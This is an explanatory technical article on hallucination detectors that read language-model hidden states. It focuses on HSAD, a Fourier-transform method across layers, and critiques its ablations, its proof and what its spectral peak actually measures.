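# Frequency analysis of language-model hidden states for detecting hallucination and anomalous behavior

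## What do these detectors read, and what do they try to predict?

Frequency analysis of hidden states is a family of methods for catching errors in the output of large language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and some of what it writes is false or unsupported by the documents it was supposed to draw on. Researchers call such output hallucination. Frequency-based detectors take the model's hidden states, which are numbers it computes internally while it processes an answer, line them up as a sequence, and apply the mathematics that engineers use on sound and radio signals. Researchers hope that false answers produce a different spectrum from true ones. Other methods check the text against an encyclopedia or a search engine, or put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree.

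### The grid of hidden states

Current language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Each layer then changes that vector twice. An attention sublayer computes a new vector from this token and the tokens before it, and the model adds the result to the vector it already has. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that works on one token's vector at a time, computes another vector from the sum, and the model adds that as well. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. In notation close to that of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024),

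$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

where $t$ is the token, $\ell$ the layer, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Neither sublayer overwrites anything: each one, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) stresses, always adds. The running sum has the name residual stream, and later papers credit this way of looking at a transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

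Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{0} + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{j} + m_t^{j}\right)$$

so the state at layer 20 contains the whole state at layer 19 as one of its terms. The additions can have any sign, and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one put in. Still, neighbouring states always differ by exactly two terms. At the top of the stack the model rescales the last state and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.

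Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates; Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 coordinates. For a fifty-token answer, LLaMA-3.1-8B computes 32 × 50 × 4,096 values, or about 6.6 million, counting only the state at the end of each layer. These values form a three-dimensional array indexed by layer, token and coordinate, which a detector has to reduce to one score.

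A trajectory is an ordered sequence of hidden states from the block, and the two natural directions for it are across layers and across tokens. A layer trajectory follows one token up through the layers, which gives 32 values for each coordinate in the LLaMA model. A token trajectory stays at one layer and moves through the answer, which gives fifty values for each coordinate in this example, though the number varies with the length of the answer.

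The two sequences differ in how they are produced as well as in length. Each layer adds two vectors to the existing state, so a token's states at consecutive layers share most of their arithmetic. The states of consecutive tokens at the same layer are not related this way, because each token has its own running sum and earlier tokens affect later ones only through attention. Smoothness along one axis therefore gives no reason to expect smoothness along the other.

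Frequency here is measured in cycles per layer or cycles per token, not cycles per second. The field's vocabulary can obscure this. For example, *LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents HSAD, a detector that applies a Fourier transform along the layer axis. The paper calls the detector's input a "hidden layer temporal signal" and compares it to brain recordings of a person who is lying, although all the values come from the processing of a single token.

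### Where the labels come from

To train or test a detector, researchers need answers that a person or program has already labeled as hallucinated or not. In practice, a study's definition of hallucination is the rule used to label these answers.

Li and colleagues use a rule that needs no human reader. Let $A$ be the model's answer, $A^*$ a reference answer from the dataset, and sim a score of how close the two are in meaning (they use BLEURT, itself a trained model). The answer counts as hallucinated when

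$$\text{sim}(A, A^*) \le \tau$$

for some fixed threshold $\tau$. The rule is cheap and it is crude. A long, correct answer can score low against a two-word reference, and a sentence with the wrong date can score high against the same sentence with the right one. Raising $\tau$ also turns more answers into hallucinations while the model and its hidden states stay exactly as they were.

Human judges avoid some of this. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had three people use web searches to check 245 statements generated by the model OPT-6.7b. The judges agreed almost 98% of the time. But all three marked the claim that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day as false, and Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

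Other benchmarks use a model to label the answers, or label something other than whether an answer is true. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six benchmarks whose labels come from quite different sources. In HaluBench, an automated judge passes or fails each answer. In RAGTruth, human experts check whether an answer is faithful to the source passages the model received, so a true statement with no basis in those passages can still be labeled unfaithful. In TruthfulQA, as used in *PARALLAX*, the model processes existing right and wrong answers instead of generating its own. A detector that does well on one of these benchmarks has learned to predict its labels, but may not have learned anything about falsehood in general.

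### Probes and label-free scores

The simplest way to use such labels is to train a probe: freeze the language model, collect its hidden states for many labelled answers, and fit a small classifier to them. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ a list of weights of the same length, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for hallucinated answers and low for correct ones. Geometrically, the probe looks for one direction in the 4,096-dimensional space along which the two groups separate. If it finds one, the label is readable from the state. That alone does not establish that the model makes any use of the direction.

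The best-known early probe for truthfulness is Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), which is nonlinear. It feeds the final token's hidden state from one chosen layer of the language model into a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. For a 4,096-number state, this network has about 1.1 million adjustable weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

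The dataset held 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the classifier could not rely on having learned what true sentences about the test topic look like. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. The same classifier reached 54% using sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so most of the signal was missing from BERT's vectors.

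*Truth is Universal* (2024) cites a later finding that SAPLMA, trained only on affirmative sentences, had learned a feature that correlated with truth within its training distribution but not outside it. It also describes how researchers later built linear classifiers on these activations, which worked well enough to suggest that models represent truthfulness along a linear direction.

SAPLMA is still a common baseline, but papers use slightly different versions of it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) keeps the original 256–128–64 network and tries six layers, while *LUMOS* (2026) tests each layer and uses the one that does best on held-out data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe SAPLMA as a logistic probe on the last layer, but Azaria and Mitchell's original used the 256–128–64 network and worked best on the 20th of 32 layers for OPT and the 16th of 32 for LLAMA2.

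All of these detectors are supervised, meaning they need hallucination labels for training. Label-free detectors, such as INSIDE and MIND in the PARALLAX comparison, compute their scores without these labels. INSIDE samples several responses to the same prompt and measures how widely their hidden states spread. MIND trains a network, but on pseudo-labels that come from the language model's own uncertainty.

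Some spectral detectors are supervised and others are not. HSAD is supervised because it passes its Fourier features to a neural network trained on labelled answers. It is in effect a probe with an extra processing step in front, so the natural baseline is the same probe without that step.

### AUROC

A detector's accuracy depends on the cutoff, so a poorly chosen cutoff can understate how well its scores separate true sentences from false ones. On the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself, the version of SAPLMA that used layer 28 reached an accuracy of 0.64 with the cutoff at 0.5, because it called about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to pick a better cutoff, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 0.71.

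AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the order directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a detector scores five answers, with higher meaning more suspicious:

| Answer | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.9 |
| B | correct | 0.6 |
| C | hallucinated | 0.4 |
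| D | correct | 0.3 |
| E | correct | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two hallucinated answers with each of the three correct ones gives six pairs. Answer A scores higher than all three correct answers, and answer C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. The detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.35 reduces the number of misclassified answers from two to one but doesn't change the AUROC.

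An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks answers backwards, so flipping the sign of its scores would help. Because AUROC compares pairs of answers, it does not depend on the proportion of hallucinated answers in the test set, which is one reason Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it for benchmarks where that proportion varies. SAPLMA at layer 28 scored 0.76. AUROC does not show which cutoff to use when deploying a detector.

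### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a finite sequence of numbers as a sum of oscillations. For a sequence $x_0, \ldots, x_{N-1}$, in the convention of NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python,

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}, \qquad k = 0, \ldots, N-1$$

Each $X_k$ measures how well the sequence matches an oscillation that completes $k$ cycles over its length. It is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the oscillation and whose angle, the phase, gives the position of the peaks. A detector that works on hidden states applies the formula to each coordinate separately.

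Take the sequence (1, 3, 2, 6). With $N = 4$ the exponential only ever takes the values 1, $-i$, $-1$ and $i$, so the sums are short:

- $X_0 = 1 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 12$
- $X_1 = 1 - 3i - 2 + 6i = -1 + 3i$
- $X_2 = 1 - 3 + 2 - 6 = -6$
- $X_3 = 1 + 3i - 2 - 6i = -1 - 3i$

$X_0$ is the DC (direct current) component, the sum of the sequence, which here is four times the mean of 3. $X_2$ is the Nyquist component, the fastest oscillation that four points can represent, and its weights alternate between plus and minus at every step. It is large in this example because the sequence goes up, down and up again. $X_3$ mirrors $X_1$. Any sequence of real numbers has this symmetry, so 32 layers yield only 17 distinct terms. A sequence of odd length has no exact Nyquist term, so adding the initial token vector to the 32 layer outputs, which makes 33 points, removes it.

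The transform is reversible. Adding the four terms and dividing by 4 gives back the first number, $(12 - 1 + 3i - 6 - 1 - 3i)/4 = 1$, and similar sums recover the others. The DFT therefore neither adds nor removes information. A detector loses information only in later steps, for example if it keeps the magnitudes and discards the phases, or keeps only the largest term. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which appears in the names of several detectors, computes the same numbers with work that grows as $N \log N$ instead of $N^2$, though the saving is small for a sequence of 32 layers.

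Squaring the magnitudes gives the spectral energy, and Parseval's identity ties it to the original sequence:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} |x_n|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} |X_k|^2$$

In the example, the left side is 1 + 9 + 4 + 36 = 50, and the right side is (144 + 10 + 36 + 10)/4 = 50. The factor $1/N$ depends on the convention. *Time Series Analysis in Frequency Domain* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that scales the transform by $1/\sqrt{N}$ in both directions, so the two energies are equal without the factor $1/N$.

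By the identity, total spectral energy is the sum of the squared values, so it doesn't depend on their order. Without the DC term, it is the sum of squared deviations from the mean, which in the example is 56/4 = 14. Any feature that depends on order must therefore come from how the energy is split between frequencies. Rearranging the sequence as (1, 2, 3, 6) leaves both totals unchanged but raises $|X_1|^2$ from 10 to 20 and lowers $|X_2|^2$ from 36 to 16.

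### Two meanings of "spectral"

Papers on hallucination detection also use "spectral" for methods based on singular values or eigenvalues, which involve no oscillation. If the hidden states of an answer are stacked as the rows of a matrix, one row per token, the matrix's singular values measure how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The states lie nearly on a line when one value is large and the rest are tiny, and they spread out when many values are similar in size. Mathematicians call this list of values a spectrum, and they use the same word for the eigenvalues of a square matrix. INSIDE and HaloScope are both spectral in this sense. INSIDE computes its score from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, and HaloScope uses a truncated singular value decomposition.

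A short example shows how the singular-value spectrum differs from the Fourier spectrum. Suppose four consecutive hidden states are $v$, $3v$, $2v$ and $6v$ for some fixed vector $v$. Their matrix has a single nonzero singular value, $\sqrt{50}$ times the length of $v$, because all four states lie along one direction. But the DFT of any coordinate in which $v$ is not zero has energy at every frequency. Shuffling the four states changes the Fourier spectrum but not the singular value.

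Graph frequency falls between the two. It measures how much a signal changes between connected nodes of a network, such as tokens linked by attention. Its "waves" are the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the connections.

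## How is a Fourier transform across layers turned into a hallucination detector?

Li and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan described their layer-axis detector, HSAD (Hidden Signal Analysis-based Detection), in September 2025, first in a short English paper and twelve days later in a longer Chinese one. Both report the same scores. The Chinese paper adds the training settings, further experiments and a theorem about which token to read.

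### From 128 vectors to 4,096 numbers

HSAD works at a single token position and takes four vectors from each layer there. Leaving out the token index, they are:

- the attention output, $a^{\ell}$
- the residual stream just after attention, $r^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell}$
- the MLP output, $m^{\ell}$
- the layer's output, $h^{\ell} = r^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$

Of the four vectors from each layer, two are updates and two are running sums, so they overlap heavily. In a 32-layer model, all 128 vectors can be computed by addition from the token's initial vector and the 64 updates.

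Li and colleagues stack the vectors as the rows of a $4l \times d$ matrix, where $l$ is the number of layers. The matrix is 128 × 4,096 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 112 × 3,584 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Each column contains the values of one coordinate across the layers, with four values per layer.

The paper is ambiguous about the order of the rows, which affects the spectrum the Fourier transform produces. The equation for the stack lists the four vectors as $h, m, r, a$, the reverse of the order in which the model computes them, but the explanation below it follows the order of computation. Someone rebuilding HSAD would have to choose between the two.

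The next step is a DFT of each column, of length $N = 4l$. Writing $Y_k^c$ for the term at frequency $k$ in column $c$, the feature for that coordinate is

$$A^c = \max_{1 \le k < N} \left|Y_k^c\right|$$

Starting at $k = 1$ leaves out the DC component, which Li and colleagues regard as an overall offset that reflects little of what changes during processing. Because the spectrum is symmetric, the maximum for LLaMA-3.1-8B is the largest of 64 distinct magnitudes.

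In this step, HSAD keeps only the largest non-DC magnitude and discards its frequency, along with the phase and every smaller term. The sequence (1, 3, 2, 6) from the earlier DFT example has non-DC magnitudes 3.16, 6 and 3.16, so its feature is 6, which comes from the Nyquist component, the highest frequency. The rearranged sequence (1, 2, 3, 6) has magnitudes 4.47, 4 and 4.47, so its feature is 4.47, which comes from the lowest nonzero frequency.

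For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the procedure reduces 524,288 numbers to 4,096, one per coordinate. This is an odd compression for a frequency-based method, because the classifier receives the height of each coordinate's tallest peak but not the frequency at which it occurs. Algebraically, that height depends heavily on the mix of updates and running sums in each column.

### The classifier

The 4,096 features go into what Li and colleagues call an enhanced MLP. Several fully connected layers, with batch normalization (rescaling each unit's values across a batch of examples), ReLU activations and dropout, shrink the input step by step to 256 numbers. One more layer turns these into a hallucination probability $\hat{y}$. Training minimizes

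$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[y \log \hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\right] + \lambda \lVert W_1 \rVert_1$$

where $y$ is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one. The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss for two classes. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights in $W_1$, which pushes many of them toward zero, so that the network leans on fewer coordinates. Li and colleagues say that this weakens the influence of uninformative frequencies. But each input is a coordinate of the hidden state, whichever frequency its peak came from, so the penalty selects coordinates and has no way to select frequencies.

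In the Chinese version, Li and colleagues train the network for 50 epochs using Adam, with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, and a learning rate that starts at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and falls along a cosine curve. They say the network works better on these features than logistic regression or a support vector machine, but give no scores for either. They also don't report the value of $\lambda$ or the widths of the layers before the last 256 units.

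The network is large for the amount of training data. Reducing 4,096 inputs to 256 takes at least a million weights, and the smallest of the four datasets has about 570 training answers. Dropout and the weight penalties are meant to limit overfitting, but they make the result depend on their settings, which a reader would want to see.

### Why the last step?

Li and colleagues build such a matrix at only one position, the step at which the model produces the last token of its answer. By then the model has processed the question and every answer token except the one it is about to write. Building a matrix at every token of the answer would multiply the computation. Azaria and Mitchell's earlier method, SAPLMA, also reads the end of the text. The Chinese version tries to prove that this is the right position.

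Write $F_i$ for everything the model computes at step $i$, with a superscript $Q$ for the $m$ question tokens and $A$ for the $n$ answer tokens. The theorem is

$$F_{n-1}^{A} \supseteq \left\{F_0^{Q}, \ldots, F_{m-1}^{Q}, F_0^{A}, \ldots, F_{n-2}^{A}\right\}$$

In words, the last step contains all the information in the steps before it. The short proof starts from the fact that the input to the last step includes all the earlier tokens. At every layer, attention computes a weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_{ik} V_k$, where $V_k$ is a vector derived from token $k$ and $\alpha_{ik}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on it. Li and colleagues then call it obvious that $F_i$ contains the information of $F_0$ to $F_{i-1}$, and the theorem follows.

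It is not obvious that the last step preserves information from the earlier ones, because a weighted sum can lose information. Suppose attention puts a weight of one half on each of two earlier tokens. If their vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the output is (1, 1). If both vectors are (1, 1), the output is also (1, 1), so nothing computed from that output can distinguish the two cases. A token whose weight is close to zero also contributes very little to the output. The proof shows that the last step has access to the earlier ones, but wrongly assumes that this access preserves their information.

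The conclusion could still be true of real models in some form. A transformer has many attention heads at every layer, and one head may keep information that another averages away. A single hidden state is also large enough to encode fifty tokens of text. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, so identifying one token takes about 17 bits and identifying fifty takes about 850, while one hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. The last state might well determine the whole text, and the text determines every earlier hidden state. But proving this would require an argument about what the model's weights do, which the theorem doesn't include.

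Even that would not be enough for HSAD to detect an error. The evidence must also be present in the last step, survive the reduction to peak heights, and be learnable by a small network from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. A wrong year in the middle of a long answer may strongly affect the states at that token but hardly affect those at the closing full stop, though this has to be tested.

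Li and colleagues tested the choice of token position by building the detector at six positions: the start, middle and end of the question, and the start, middle and end of the answer. The end of the answer gave the best detection on both models. This supports using that position on these datasets, where the answers are mostly short. It gives the theorem little support, because we would expect much the same ranking simply from how much of the text the model has access to at each position. At the question positions, the model has not yet written the answer that the label is about. At the first token, the hidden states depend only on that token, so if all prompts open with the same token, they are identical for every question and no classifier can beat chance.

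Li and colleagues cap answers at 64 new tokens, and their LLaMA is the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. Base models often keep writing after they have answered. When an answer hits the cap, the "last token" that the detector uses is wherever the text was cut off, which may not be the end of a thought. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

### The tests and the scores

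The tests use two language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B-instruct, and four question-answering datasets: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), TriviaQA (trivia questions), NQ Open (real Google search queries), and SciQ (science exam questions). Each model writes its own answers at a temperature of 1.0, with a beam search that keeps five candidate continuations. The answers are labeled with the BLEURT rule, but neither version of the paper gives the threshold or the share of answers that counted as hallucinated.

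For each dataset, Li and colleagues hold out 30% of the questions for testing and train on the rest. They report AUROC as a percentage, so 82.5 means 0.825. The table compares HSAD with HaloScope, the strongest competitor on Qwen. The test-set sizes are calculated from the 30% share.

| Dataset | Questions | Test set | HSAD, Qwen | HaloScope, Qwen | HSAD, LLaMA | HaloScope, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
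| TruthfulQA | 817 | 245 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 70.6 |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 300 | 94.7 | 76.6 | 85.5 | 76.1 |
| NQ Open | 3,610 | 1,083 | 88.3 | 65.7 | 80.7 | 62.7 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 2,988 | 92.1 | 73.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |

HSAD outscores all ten other methods in every column of the paper's comparison. On Qwen, it leads HaloScope by an average of 15 points. On LLaMA, the runner-up is usually a different method, such as SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree (80.2 on TriviaQA), or perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's text is under its own predictions (71.4 on TruthfulQA). HSAD leads the best competitor on each dataset by an average of just under 11 points on LLaMA.

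Most of these gaps are too large to be noise from the test set. The exception is TruthfulQA on Qwen, where HSAD leads by 1.2 points. With 245 test answers, half of them hallucinated, an AUROC of 82.5 has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so this lead is within the noise. The abstract claims an improvement of more than ten points on TruthfulQA, which is wrong for Qwen.

The other gaps are partly due to HSAD learning from hallucination labels, which none of the ten competitors does in the same way. *HaloScope*, for example, learns from unlabelled answers, so *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements many hallucination detectors, lists it as fitted to pseudo-labels. The table does not include an ordinary supervised probe.

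HSAD's scores show that its features predict BLEURT-based labels well on new questions from the datasets used in training. Li and colleagues also read the scores as evidence of "cross-domain generalization", but the design can't support that because they didn't train a detector on one subject, such as trivia, and test it on another, such as science. Azaria and Mitchell's older experiment was a harder test in this respect because it held out a whole topic at a time.

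### What happens without the Fourier transform?

Li and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The most important one for a frequency-based method is the removal of the FFT. They skipped the transform and took the largest raw value in each column as the feature, keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. Detection got clearly worse on both models, and in the Chinese version they conclude that the spectrum carries the essential information. (The English version describes the same control and then draws a conclusion about using all the layers, which this control doesn't vary.)

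The experiment shows that the height of the largest Fourier peak is a better feature than the largest raw value, but this is a weak comparison because the raw maximum depends on sign. Flipping the signs of the earlier sequence (1, 3, 2, 6) gives (−1, −3, −2, −6). The Fourier peak is 6 for both, but the largest raw value drops from 6 to −1. In any coordinate whose large values are negative, the control therefore discards them and keeps a small one. This flaw is enough to explain why the control does worse, without any appeal to oscillation. Taking the largest *absolute* value would have fixed it.

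The control differs from HSAD in a second way. HSAD drops the DC component, which removes each column's average, while the control's raw maximum still includes it. If the average varies between answers for reasons unrelated to their truth, removing it could improve detection by itself, and subtracting the mean does that without a Fourier transform.

Better controls would take little compute. One is to use the standard deviation of each column, which ignores the order of the samples. Another is to shuffle the 128 rows into one fixed random order, the same for every answer, before taking the FFT. The shuffled columns would hold the same values but no longer follow the order of the model's layers. If HSAD scored as well on them, the frequencies would not be helping it detect hallucinations. A third control is a plain probe on one good layer.

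### More layers and more vectors

In another ablation, Li and colleagues compared using a single layer, a few randomly chosen layers, and all the layers as input. Using all the layers worked best, and performance rose with the number of sampled layers until it levelled off near the full set. They take this as a sign that hallucination shows up in how the states evolve across layers, and describe the single-layer variant as a static snapshot.

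A simpler reading is that more layers give the detector more information. Li and colleagues don't specify which single layer they used, and the choice matters a great deal, since Azaria and Mitchell's probe did best around the middle of the stack. It is also unclear what the single-layer variant computes. If it keeps all four vectors from its layer, the DFT has four samples per coordinate. If it keeps only one, the DFT has only a DC component, so the variant must bypass the transform.

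A DFT assumes evenly spaced samples, which choosing layers at random doesn't guarantee. If the sampled layers are 3, 4, 17 and 30, the transform treats the step from 4 to 17 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and its frequencies no longer correspond to cycles per layer. The detector nevertheless improved steadily as Li and colleagues added layers. This could be because the features mostly reflect the size of the values in the stack, or because a real frequency signal becomes cleaner as the gaps fill in, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

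The last ablation, which appears only in the Chinese version, compares using all four vectors from each layer with using one at a time. All four together worked best, so Li and colleagues infer that the parts of a layer carry complementary information about errors. But the gain can't come from four independent sources, because the two running sums follow from the updates. Adding vectors also changes the signal. A column of layer outputs alone is a sequence of running sums, while the full column switches between sums and updates within every layer.

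Other work suggests that reading across layers can help without frequency analysis. In the same month, *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a probe that processes the activations of the whole residual stream as one joint sequence. The abstract describes no Fourier step, and Suresh and colleagues report better detection than their baselines with five language models on three tasks. Comparing the two methods directly would be a better test of the FFT's value than the raw-maximum control is.

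### Code, peer review and successors

HSAD seems to have no public code or peer-reviewed version. The preprint record of Li and colleagues listed neither in September 2025, and the Chinese version is laid out as a journal submission with the receipt and revision dates left blank. Without code, another group would have to guess the BLEURT threshold, the order of the four vectors, the network's widths and the strength of the sparsity penalty, so a failed replication could always be due to a wrong guess.

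The method's origins are also hard to trace. Li and colleagues credit "Zhou et al." with an earlier Fourier analysis of how language models process true and fabricated information, but their reference number is for *LLM Factoscope*, a 2024 paper by He, Gong and others.

The eight people who wrote the English HSAD paper do have a peer-reviewed detector, *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It projects hidden states onto a subspace that they associate with reasoning. They report an AUROC of 92.8 on TriviaQA, 7.5% better than the previous best method. HSAD's TriviaQA scores were 92.1 and 86.7, and including either would have made that margin smaller, so the comparison either left HSAD out or used a set-up in which it scored lower.

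As of October 2026, no later detector seems to have applied a Fourier transform along the layer axis, so the published evidence for this approach is still the eight scores and accompanying ablations that Li and colleagues reported for HSAD. Several later detectors use similar terms for different operations. *D-Score* (2026) computes the singular spectrum of the hidden states and reports results from the best layer for each model. Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph of attention between tokens. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* extracts high frequencies from the way attention varies as the model generates text.

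## What does the strongest frequency across layers actually measure?

HSAD gives its classifier one number per coordinate, the height of the tallest non-DC peak in the spectrum of that coordinate's column of the stack. In many coordinates, this number is probably the absolute value of the hidden state's sum over the layers. Neither HSAD paper contains the calculation behind this claim. The calculation relies only on the stacking order that Li and colleagues publish and on ordinary residual connections, which they say both sublayers have.

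### The Nyquist component is a layer sum

In the Chinese paper's equations, the stack runs from the last layer down to the first, and each layer $j$ supplies its vectors in the order $h^j, m^j, r^j, a^j$. The Nyquist component multiplies the rows by +1 and −1 in turn. Every layer supplies four rows, so the signs start again at +1 in each layer, and layer $j$ contributes

$$h^j - m^j + r^j - a^j$$

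The residual equations simplify this. Since $h^j = r^j + m^j$, the difference $h^j - m^j$ is $r^j$. Since $r^j = h^{j-1} + a^j$, the difference $r^j - a^j$ is $h^{j-1}$. The contribution is therefore $r^j + h^{j-1}$, or $2h^{j-1} + a^j$, and summing over the $l$ layers gives

$$Y_{N/2} = \sum_{j=1}^{l}\left(2h^{j-1} + a^j\right)$$

The DC component adds the same rows without alternating signs:

$$Y_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{l}\left(2h^{j} + a^j\right)$$

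Subtracting one from the other cancels every state except the first and the last:

$$Y_0 - Y_{N/2} = 2\left(h^l - h^0\right)$$

The Nyquist component contains nearly the same sum as the DC component. HSAD keeps the Nyquist component whenever it is the largest, even though Li and colleagues discard the DC component as an offset.

Consider one coordinate in a model with two layers. It starts at 1.0. In layer 1, attention adds 0.2 and the MLP subtracts 0.1, which leaves 1.1. In layer 2, attention adds 0.3 and the MLP adds 0.1, which leaves 1.5. The column in the stack is then 1.5, 0.1, 1.4, 0.3, 1.1, −0.1, 1.2, 0.2, and its spectrum is:

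| Frequency $k$ | 0 (DC) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (Nyquist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 5.7 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 4.7 |

HSAD's feature for this coordinate is 4.7, which matches the formula: (2 × 1.0 + 0.2) + (2 × 1.1 + 0.3) = 4.7. The feature differs from the DC component by 1.0, which is twice the rise from 1.0 to 1.5.

The column oscillates only because of how the stack interleaves its rows. Large running sums alternate with small updates, for true and false answers alike. In signal processing, inserting zeros between the samples of a recording has the same effect, copying the low end of the spectrum to the high end. If we set the four updates in the example to zero, DC and Nyquist both equal exactly 5.2.

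Reordering the rows would move the peak. If the stack listed each layer as $h, r, m, a$, with the two running sums side by side, the same eight numbers would have a Nyquist component of only 0.5, and the largest non-DC magnitude would be 3.34, at $k = 2$. The strongest frequency would be half what it was, even though the model and its answer hadn't changed.

The papers are ambiguous about row order, but this matters little here. Listing each layer as $a, r, m, h$ instead of $h, m, r, a$ flips the sign of the Nyquist component without changing its magnitude, and reversing the whole stack changes no magnitudes. It matters more that some libraries return the last layer's output only after the model's final normalization, because the identity then needs a correction for that row.

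Each hidden state is a sum of updates, so we can also work out how much weight each sublayer's output has in the Nyquist component. In a 32-layer model, the initial token vector has a weight of 64, the first attention output 63, the first MLP output 62, and so on down to 1 for the last attention output. The last MLP output has a weight of zero, so what the final MLP adds just before the model picks its next token has no effect on this component.

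### Shuffling the layers

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the Nyquist component stays exactly the same if we cut the stack into blocks of four rows, one per layer, and shuffle them.

Depth still affects the value because early updates appear in more of the running sums than late ones do. But the model produces those sums, and averaging the hidden states over the layers would give the same weighting, so the Fourier transform adds no information about order to this component.

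This is awkward for a method that Li and colleagues present as a reading of how the model's reasoning unfolds. Shuffling the seconds of an electroencephalogram would make it useless for studying how a brain response develops. *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention* (2026) makes the related point that vocabulary indices are in an arbitrary order, so applying a Fourier transform across them does not in itself give the result meaning. Layers do have a real order, but the Nyquist component does not reflect it.

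The component of HSAD's spectrum at $k = l$, or one cycle per layer, is also unaffected by the order of the layers. Its weights repeat every four rows, so it depends only on the total attention output and the total MLP output. All the remaining frequencies change when the layers are reordered.

### Are the running sums large enough?

The Nyquist component is strongest when the running sums are much larger than the updates and keep the same sign through most of the stack. Measurements on real models support the claim about size. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran ten grade-school maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of the LLaMA model in the HSAD tests. The length of the residual stream vector grew rapidly with depth, while the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, each layer's contribution stayed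 fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

Comparing directions also showed that much of the first half of the network tended to erase part of what the residual stream already held, while the second half mostly strengthened it. A state that later layers strengthen is likely to keep its sign, so its values won't cancel out when summed across layers.

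Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that this growth follows from the design. Even an update at right angles to the stream makes it longer. Sixty-four updates of equal length add up to a vector eight times as long as one update if they are perpendicular to each other, and 64 times as long if they all point the same way. A later layer could keep pace by writing larger updates, but it would need larger weights, which the usual training recipe penalizes.

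These results concern the length of the whole vector, whereas HSAD works on one coordinate at a time. Individual coordinates can hover around zero while the vector grows, and their sum across layers may be small. So the Nyquist component probably isn't the strongest in every coordinate, and how often it is would have to be measured.

When the Nyquist component is the strongest, the late layers probably contribute most of its sum. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the length of the hidden state stays low and stable through the early and middle layers, then rises steeply in roughly the last quarter. Those late layers can outweigh the others even though the Nyquist component counts their updates fewer times.

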